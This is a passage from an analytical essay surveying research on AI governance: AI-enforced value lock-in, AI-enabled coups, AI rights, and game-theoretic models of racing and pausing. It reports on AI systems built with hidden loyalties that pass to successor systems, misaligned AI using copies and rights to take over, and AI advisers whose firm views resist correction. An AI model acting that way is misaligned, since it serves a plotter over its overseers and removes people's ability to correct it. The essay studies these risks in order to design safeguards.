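Their argument starts with how a regime could record its values. Laws and scriptures are poor records, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions, and officials could start a fresh copy of it centuries later. Computers can also correct damaged data by keeping several copies and following the majority. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of damage, the majority of five copies would be wrong about once in 100,000 times, and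 the majority of 11 about once in two billion. Copies on different continents would survive anything short of a worldwide disaster.

The regime would then need AI systems that kept acting on those values. This requires solving alignment, but Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version of the problem would do, because the systems would only need to be human-level and a regime with no rivals could use slow and expensive methods to check them. Even well-aligned systems might change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could keep restarting them from the original copy, and give hard cases to several copies that had heard the arguments in different orders. A very cautious regime could ban philosophy or stop technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the others because they cannot rule out every way an AI system's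 values might drift.

Finally, the regime must be safe from overthrow. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one that already dominates the world's armies and economy and could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, more than five times what the world produces now. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade. After ten years at the fastest rate, the surveillance would cost about $2.3 trillion a year. The regime might also need much less surveillance, as long as it could stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for space without permission.

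They conclude that such a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, and perhaps for trillions if it spread into space and met no aliens. They claim only that this is possible. The last step of their argument assumes that somebody has won control of the world, so it explains how a world government could last but not how it would arise. Holden Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the weakest points in his own writing about AI, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. The case for caution does not depend on such long spans of time, because even a tyranny that lasted 300 years would take up the whole lives of most people born under it.

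Lock-in could also happen by agreement. Two governments might build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, and the systems might keep enforcing it after both governments regretted it.

### Seizing power with the help of AI

One way to gain that much control is a coup in which, as Amodei fears, AI takes the place of people who might refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that even an established democracy would be at risk. They describe three dangers:

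- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey one person. During a crisis, for example, an army might hurry to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the president, with no rule for what to do when the two conflict.
- A company's chief executive could have AI systems built with a hidden loyalty. If those systems then helped to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached the armed forces.
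- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

They were writing in early 2025, and all three need AI far more capable than the systems of that time. They would like the safeguards to be ready before such AI exists. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty. Independent auditors would look for such loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. Security rules would apply to the chief executive as well as to junior staff, and no single person would command enough military AI to carry out a coup. Companies would also tell several outside bodies, including legislators from every major party, what their systems could do and who was using them.

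Another safeguard is for armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers, though this raises the chance that at least one has hidden a loyalty in its systems. If each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of having done so, the chance that all three have is one in 1,000, but the chance that at least one has is 27%. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those troops could keep other forces from stepping in, so buying from several suppliers works only if the systems without hidden loyalties are able to intervene.

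One objection is that anyone strong enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept that this might happen, but reply that a government cannot unilaterally rewrite its contracts with AI companies, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many leaders might also seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The last point seems the strongest, since ordinary security could remove most such opportunities. The reply about contracts is weaker, because a president who had already subdued the courts could probably force a company to change its terms.

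The safeguards also conflict with the secrecy that keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists and foreign spies. Davidson and colleagues would give the public access to most capabilities and restrict the most dangerous ones to a group that includes auditors and several branches of government. They would avoid a single national project unless other dangers made it necessary, so they disagree with those who want one alliance to win first.

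### Which problems can wait

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that alignment is one of several problems worth working on before superintelligence arrives. Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only one, since they believe that aligned AI can solve the rest and that nothing else will matter if alignment fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while people and institutions go on deciding at their usual speed. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

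To decide whether to leave a problem to superintelligence, they ask whether the problem will arrive before AI can deal with it, whether a chance to act will disappear in the meantime, and whether work done now would change who gets AI's help, or when.

Drug discovery can mostly wait. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, extra money for today's methods will help only the patients who fall ill before then. Waiting also doesn't close off any opportunity, since a drug discovered in 2035 will work just as well as one discovered in 2030. But people will still die because of the delay, which is the basis of Bostrom's argument for speed.

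Claims on space are different. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first country or company to capture a good part of it could outgrow all the others without fighting anyone. Russia became a great power partly by taking land while it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it still holds most of that land. The same could happen on a far larger scale beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light, enough to send one to each galaxy within reach, would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Probes launched later could not overtake these by much, and settlers might find a star system easy to defend.

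A superintelligence built after such a race could propose a fairer division, but the owners would have little reason to accept it. Existing law offers weak protection. The Outer Space Treaty has hardly changed in nearly 60 years and does not make clear which private uses of space resources it forbids. Governments are likely to make major new agreements on space in about 2027, which may be an unusual chance to change the rules.

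People can decide later how to divide the galaxies, as long as they act now to prevent anyone from taking them first. A similar approach can work for digital minds, since better science may eventually show which AI systems can feel. Meanwhile, companies that profit from owning AI have a reason to train their systems never to ask for rights, and the public may get used to the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to factory farming, where breeders have made chickens grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s.

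Granting full rights quickly could be just as hard to undo. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, one system that doubled its copies each day would outnumber humanity in 33 days. Money and legal rights might also make it easier for misaligned systems to take over. These risks are a good reason to start with modest protections that a legislature can revise.

This approach may need more time than is available. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and treaties often take years to negotiate. If superintelligence arrives in one to two years, as Greenblatt expects, governments could probably change their contracts with AI companies in time, but not space law.

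### Time limits, better voting and AI advisers

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists actions people could take now. He warns that he has not examined the ideas closely and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful.

Major new laws and institutions could have an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The founders of Intelsat began with temporary agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The time limit helped persuade other countries to join. MacAskill thinks the same approach would suit rules about AI rights, space and perhaps a joint project to build AGI, since nobody yet knows what the right rules are. Laws and institutions could also expire after a certain amount of computation instead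 of a number of years, because 20 years might be far too long during an intelligence explosion.

A time limit is only useful if somebody can enforce it. Intelsat's members could not have used its satellites to ignore the deadline by force. A project that had built superintelligence might be able to ignore its deadline this way, so its partners would need some power of their own to enforce it. MacAskill suggests that American allies build more data centres and chip factories, which would also give them more say during the intelligence explosion.

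He suggests rules for space that take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. A new treaty could also require international approval for travel beyond the solar system, except for science. He thinks such a clause might meet little opposition now, since hardly anyone expects to need it soon. But for the same reason, governments might sign without taking the clause seriously and drop it as soon as it became expensive.

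MacAskill also proposes improving how groups make decisions. In most elections, voters pick one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Suppose 40% of voters want to claim space resources immediately and 60% want to wait, but those who want to wait split evenly between two plans. The immediate claim wins with 40%, although most voters oppose it. Under approval voting, people can vote for every option they find acceptable. If everyone who wants to wait votes for both plans, each plan gets 60%. Countries rarely change their voting systems, because a change takes power from those who won under the old one. New institutions offer a better opportunity, and their founders could first test different systems in AI simulations.

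AI could also help individuals reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Similar systems could check facts, make forecasts or advise ministers. MacAskill suggests an independent agency to rate AI models by how well they help people form accurate beliefs. He thinks society is more likely to use AI advice too little than too much, because governments are slow to buy new technology and officials may not trust it.

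MacAskill's fear of relying too little on AI is harder to accept if alignment is difficult. An AI that changes people's minds for good reasons could also change them for bad ones, and officials in a hurry might not notice the difference. He wants AI advisers with enough moral character to object when a leader asks for something selfish. He admits that this may conflict with making them easy to correct, since a system with firm moral views may resist attempts to change them.

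He also considers helping responsible people gain power, and reaches the awkward result that a single ruler could offer better odds than several independent groups. Suppose the future will be good only if people solve five separate problems, and a different group has a 50% chance of solving each. All five go well only about 3% of the time. A single ruler who would get either everything right or everything wrong would offer better odds even with only a 40% chance of getting everything right. MacAskill does not recommend a single ruler. People are bad at judging who is responsible, especially when judging themselves, and others would resist. The example also assumes that one failure would spoil everything and that a ruler's judgement would be equally good on every subject. Neither seems likely enough to justify giving anyone power that nobody could take back.

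### The long reflection and the good intermediate state

These measures would only postpone the largest questions, such as what to do with the resources of other galaxies. Some philosophers would settle them through a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from extinction and under no time pressure. People could then work out their values before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the idea in *The Precipice*.

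In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) argues for a broader goal that he calls "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society would be very likely to reach one of the best possible futures. He complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described a good world to follow it. He does not want to design an ideal society himself, because attempts at utopia have a bad record. The version on Forethought's website describes the long reflection as one proposal for viatopia. Another is a "grand bargain", in which people with different values divide the universe's resources between them.

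Viatopia is easier to support than any particular utopia, because people who disagree about which future is best could all want to stay safe and keep their options open. But it is hard to tell which state of society leads to the best futures without knowing something about those futures. MacAskill's essay explains the concept and leaves the details for later, so a government could not yet use it to decide what to build.

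### Who would make everyone wait

A long reflection would need some authority to stop people who would rather not wait. If one company launched probes to other galaxies while everyone else was still debating, the debate would lose much of its purpose. The authority would therefore have to detect and prevent secret launches, perhaps for centuries. To do this, it would need much of the power that Finnveden and colleagues think could make a regime permanent. Its officials might also keep extending the wait, as Bostrom fears would happen with a pause.

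*Viatopia and Buy-In*, a forum post, says the main challenge is perhaps persuading everyone. It proposes tailoring the idea's presentation to each group's interests and looking for compromises that benefit them all. That might work for a ban on settling other star systems, because people now alive would lose very little and, unlike a halt to AI, the ban would not delay any cures. A ban on using resources inside the solar system would be harder to maintain, because a country that broke it could gain an enormous advantage within a few years.

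Enforcing a wait also favours whoever has the most money and political power when it begins. People with little of either might reasonably ask why they should accept that distribution during a long reflection. Sharing ownership of AI early would make the reflection fairer and probably easier to sustain.

### What if people never agree

Centuries of discussion may not lead people to the same values. If moral questions have correct answers that careful thinkers tend to find, people may converge. If not, their conclusions may depend on their starting views, or even on the order in which they heard the arguments. Finnveden and colleagues foresee the same problem for AI systems. AI systems that are very good at persuasion could also produce agreement that has little to do with the quality of the arguments.

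A grand bargain needs less agreement. One group might want to keep the Earth and the solar system much as they are, while another wants as many flourishing people as possible. If the second group settled distant galaxies and left the solar system alone, both would get nearly everything they wanted. The bargain fails when one group finds another's plans intolerable. For example, people who believe that digital minds can suffer will not accept a deal that lets another group torture such minds, even in a different galaxy.

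### Choices worth closing

Keeping every option open may also be a mistake. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will eventually enter one. A 1% annual chance of permanent tyranny, for example, becomes a 63% chance over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. People who want to go on choosing must therefore rule out some choices permanently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make an institution stable against all changes except those that people endorse, such as changes they reach by voting or moral reflection.

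This fits badly with Jefferson's expiry dates. A ban on tyranny that needed renewal every 20 years would be weakest when a would-be tyrant controlled the legislature. But a permanent ban needs a person or an AI system to decide what counts as tyranny, and a bad definition would be as hard to remove as a good one. If AI systems had permanent orders to "preserve democracy", they might block a better form of government that nobody has thought of yet.

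A narrow ban would carry less of this risk. It could forbid a few acts that judges can recognise without agreeing on what a good society is, such as cancelling elections indefinitely or giving one person sole command of a country's military AI. Laws on AI rights, space and the economy could still expire and come up for debate again. The judges would need their own AI systems to investigate violations, and those systems would have to come from developers the government of the day did not control.

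## Which assumptions decide between the proposals

Aschenbrenner and MIRI's researchers both think superintelligence could come soon and escape control, but he wants America to win the race to build it, while they want to end the race. They disagree mainly about things nobody can yet check, such as whether alignment will take months or decades. The table lists roughly what would have to be true for each proposal to work.

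| Proposal | Time available | Difficulty of alignment | Size of lead | Trust between rivals | Verification | Whose benefit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning first | A few years to set up the project | Solvable within the lead | One to three years | Little, until the winner offers terms | Little | The winning side, then those who accept its terms |
| Threatened sabotage (MAIM) | Months to notice and respond | Any | Too small to finish before an attack | Little | Must show how close a rival is | States that fear domination |
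| Resilience and defensive technology | Years to build defences | Moderate at most | Too small to conquer others | Some | Must tell defence from racing | Everyone the defences reach |
| A halt (MIRI, Aguirre) | Time to negotiate, then perhaps decades | Very hard | Unimportant | Some | Must find hidden chips and research | Everyone, including later generations |
| Plan A | A deal by about 2029, then ten years | Solvable in ten years with AI's help | Close to none | Some | Must cover chips, research and growth | Everyone, though Americans get more |
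| Moving fast, then pausing | A year or so after AGI | Much easier once AGI exists | Four to 16 months | None, if one company pauses alone | Must test the AI itself | People now alive |
| Plans B, C and D | From almost none to three years | Solvable in that time with AI's help | From none to three years | Little | Must test the AI itself | Depends on who controls the project |
| Pacing | An extra year or two | Today's models teach enough | Enough to stay ahead of China | Some, between companies | Evaluators inside each company | Democracies first |
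| Sharing the gains | A promise before the winner is clear | Solvable | Still uncertain | High | Courts, or a share of control | From one country to the whole world |
| Keeping choices open | Laws in place before superintelligence | Solvable | Too small to dominate others | High | Must find hidden loyalties and secret space launches | Later generations above all |

Aschenbrenner's and MIRI's proposals differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how hard alignment is. That difficulty determines whether any lead could be long enough and whether the benefits of a long halt outweigh its harms.

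If superintelligence is one to two years away, as Greenblatt expects, the proposals most likely to be ready are those that one company or government can start alone, such as Plan C. But these need alignment to be fairly easy. The proposals that could cope with hard alignment depend on treaties, which take years. If superintelligence is close and alignment is very hard, almost nothing in the table fits except an emergency stop of the kind Buterin wants governments to prepare.

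Some preparations also work against others. Export controls, for example, help with winning first and with Plan B but make a joint slowdown harder to arrange. The size of the lead is hard to know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

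People who agree on all these facts can still choose different proposals if they disagree about whether to count the interests of later generations. Bostrom's models leave those interests out, and including them makes a long delay easier to justify.

### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance, has a stricter test for proposals. A proposal must offer an end state worth reaching and a believable path to it. The group calls this a "theory of victory", a term borrowed from the military.

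In the end state, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future has to stay so low that the average wait before a catastrophe is hundreds or thousands of years. A 1% annual risk would be too high, since the average wait would be only 100 years. People must also remain free to decide later what kind of future they want. The path to this end state has to specify what people should do, so hoping that AI progress hits an unexpected barrier does not count. It should also work for a range of timelines and levels of difficulty, or include a different plan for each.

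The group discusses three candidates without choosing between them. The first is an indefinite moratorium. The second is an "AI Leviathan", which is either a single well-controlled AI system or an agency equipped with advanced AI, with the power to prevent a catastrophe anywhere. The third is defensive acceleration, as long as defence stays ahead of attack.

By this standard, the world is not yet safe from nuclear weapons, because mutual assured destruction works only while leaders act rationally. Soon after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its nuclear monopoly to make other countries disarm or join a close alliance. The United States did not do so, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A country that won the race to superintelligence might also hesitate to impose terms on everyone else.

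Few of the proposals in the table pass the test. MAIM shares the weakness of nuclear deterrence and is meant only to delay superintelligence. Plan C leaves the end state for AI systems to find, and Amodei's pacing would gain a year or two without settling what comes next. MIRI's treaty would pass only if researchers solved alignment before hidden chips and better algorithms made the treaty unreliable. But the test is too strict for deciding what to do first. A plan that gains only ten years may be the best start if people use those years to find a lasting solution.

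### Matching the strategy to the time and the difficulty

A related framework compares three strategies across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty:

- Cooperative development uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy companies ahead. Their aligned AI then defends everyone against dangerous systems.
- Strategic advantage is close to Aschenbrenner's plan for a government-led race.
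- A global moratorium slows or stops the most advanced work.

The timelines for AI that can do any job a person could do remotely range from about three years to more than 30. On timelines longer than about 20 years, cooperative development comes out best even if alignment is hard, because researchers and regulators have time to learn. If the timeline is shorter than about five years and alignment is fairly easy, strategic advantage becomes more attractive, because rivals are less likely to cooperate and a dominant country could stop others from misusing AI.

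If alignment is very hard, a moratorium is best unless there is plenty of time before superintelligence arrives, since it does not matter who builds a system that nobody can control. A moratorium may also be best if superintelligence is almost here, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. The best choice is least certain when the difficulty of alignment and the time left fall between these extremes.

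Cooperative development also keeps the most options open. A government that starts with it can later tighten the rules into a moratorium or begin a national project. Returning to cooperation from a race is much harder, because a race damages the relations that cooperation depends on. Moving from a moratorium to cooperation is possible, but it could cause the sudden advance that Davidson fears under Plan A.

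These findings assume that governments could carry out any of the three strategies, and that the person choosing has no other reason to prefer one. This is a serious limitation when time is short, because the framework then favours a moratorium. Governments would have the least time to negotiate one, and the framework's creators consider it the hardest of the three strategies to get governments to adopt.

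Another objection is that the framework gives too little weight to how bad misalignment would be. Suppose racing brings a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, while a moratorium brings a 5% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of tyranny. Anyone who thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as tyranny should prefer the moratorium. The framework itself ranks avoiding extinction among its top priorities and avoiding an authoritarian future lower, so its support for racing when alignment is moderately hard needs more defence. The best defence is that somebody more careless might otherwise build the system first, but that depends on what rivals would do.

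### Two states and a halt

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows when a government would keep to a halt out of self-interest. Two states each choose whether to race or halt. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If both halt, each gets 0.7. A state that races while the other halts is sure to finish first, but it may lose control of what it builds.

If that risk is 40%, racing alone is worth 0.6, so neither state wants to break the halt. If the risk is 20%, racing alone is worth 0.8, and the halt breaks. The dividing line is 30%, so two governments that agree about everything else could end up in a race because one of them thinks the risk is below that.

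Other assumptions change this threshold. Suppose the risk is 20%, and that if inspectors catch a cheat in time, both states race with equal chances of winning, an outcome worth 0.4 to each. The halt then holds if inspectors have more than a 25% chance of catching the cheat in time. It also holds without inspectors if governments consider a catastrophe much worse than losing. If they value a catastrophe at −1, racing alone is worth only 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), less than the 0.7 they get from the halt. But a government that worries about people dying during the delay might value the halt at only 0.5, and it would then race even at a 40% risk.

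A halt also requires each state to trust the other. At a risk of 40%, if its rival races, a state gets 0 by halting and 0.3 by racing too, so it should halt only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will also halt. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, it would need to be only about 11% sure, because they made racing alone worth much less than a mutual halt.

### Three models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Each team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's succeeds, and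 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. When *μ* and the teams' hostility, *e*, are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), they take full precautions.

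In this model, disaster is more likely when teams know more about their rivals. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead. This seems to be only limited evidence against the open research that Plan A requires, because teams in the model cannot make agreements or respond to each other over time. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

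Researchers at RAND focus on two countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country choose a baseline pace or a faster, riskier one. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one speeds up, the slower country still has a probability *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either speeds up, both pay a cost *c* for the danger. Speeding up is then the best choice, whatever the other country does, when

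(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so the left side is 20. If *c* is 10, both countries speed up and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 at the baseline pace. If *c* is 30, each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it. But if one speeds up, the other still gets 20 more by following than by holding back, however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the danger and have ways to coordinate.

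Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, a state can race, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe, which lowers its chance of winning against a racing rival. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs *C*, which can be greater than 1. A state should pause even while its rival races if

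*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

Here *s* is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. *B* now stands for the advantage a state gains from racing, not the second country's payoff. It equals (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest and *σ* is 0.2, both race when *C* is below about 0.76. Between 0.76 and 2.2, each should pause only if it expects the other to pause, so the result depends on trust. Above 2.2, each should pause whatever the other does. If *σ* is 0.1, speed matters more and the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that only the trailing state races.

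### Whether a careful winner makes everyone safe

In both models, a mutual slowdown can last if the danger is great enough. The models differ on what a country should do if its rival is already racing. In RAND's model, both countries bear the danger if either one speeds up, even if the slower and more careful country finishes first, so holding back cannot protect anyone from a racing rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends only on how safe the winner's system is. A country that pauses and still wins removes the danger, so pausing can be worthwhile even though it lowers the country's chance of winning.

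The better assumption depends on what happens after somebody wins. If the careful winner can stop its rival from finishing a reckless project, Roussel and colleagues are right. If it can't, the rival may still build a system that threatens everyone, which is why Yudkowsky said one aligned AI would not be enough. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the race as over when somebody wins, and that a loser who carried on would change the risk. So their argument for pausing alone works best if the winner can control everyone else's AI projects, which brings back the danger of concentrated power.

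Their moratorium also differs from MIRI's. In their model, two states that both pause still end up with a safe superintelligence and one winner, which is closer to Bostrom's temporary pause. A government that expects a halt to last for decades would have to assign it a separate value, as in the two-state example.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. Racing makes sense if each player expects to suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it and can avoid only the extra loss of coming second. Evidence of greater danger would not be enough to stop such a race, because each player would also need a reason to believe that stopping would make the other stop.

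Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This is weak evidence that the leaders who would have to order a pause are worried, especially after Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. The group's essay, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), accepts that current investment suggests the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm.

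### What rivals can see, and when

Rivals can also respond to each other during the race. In January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and models their problem. Each of two firms can stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, stopping first is fairly safe because the other has reason to follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

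The result also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational, rather than a fanatic who will never stop. Firms always race to disaster when trust is low, but rational firms very rarely do when it is high. At a middling level of trust, either can happen, and somewhat faster monitoring may do harm because each firm waits for the other to stop first. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough, which supports Kokotajlo's preference for continuous publication over monthly audits.

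*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, they may race or pace themselves. If it is high, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not.

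Under their formulas, if racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year and safety improves at half the firms' top speed, pacing is more profitable for both only if racing carries the equivalent of at least a 10% chance of disaster each year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a smaller yearly chance of killing everyone would not be enough to make them slow down. Even when the risk is above 10%, they can get stuck in a race although pacing would be more profitable for both.

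Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new models until release, since a firm that breaks its promise can build a longer lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous because the teams in their model made one choice and could not react. When rivals can react, information lets them answer restraint with restraint. Evaluators now working inside AI companies could therefore have either effect. Reports that a rival is close behind could make a company hurry, while quick proof that the rival has slowed down could help the company slow down too.

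Cooperation may become harder as AGI gets closer. In a version of RAND's model with many rounds, countries also benefit from ordinary AI progress. With the earlier numbers, *c* at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, a country keeps to the baseline pace if it gains at least 1.1 more per round that way than by speeding up alone. If the chance is 50%, the required gain rises to 10. This counts against Stein-Perlman's hope that coordination will become easier near the end, although clearer evidence of danger would raise *c* and could outweigh the effect.

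A country's best choice also depends on what it believes its rival is doing now. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right and the danger is great enough, the United States would lose little by holding back for now. But it cannot tell from China's frequent model releases whether China has begun an all-out effort.
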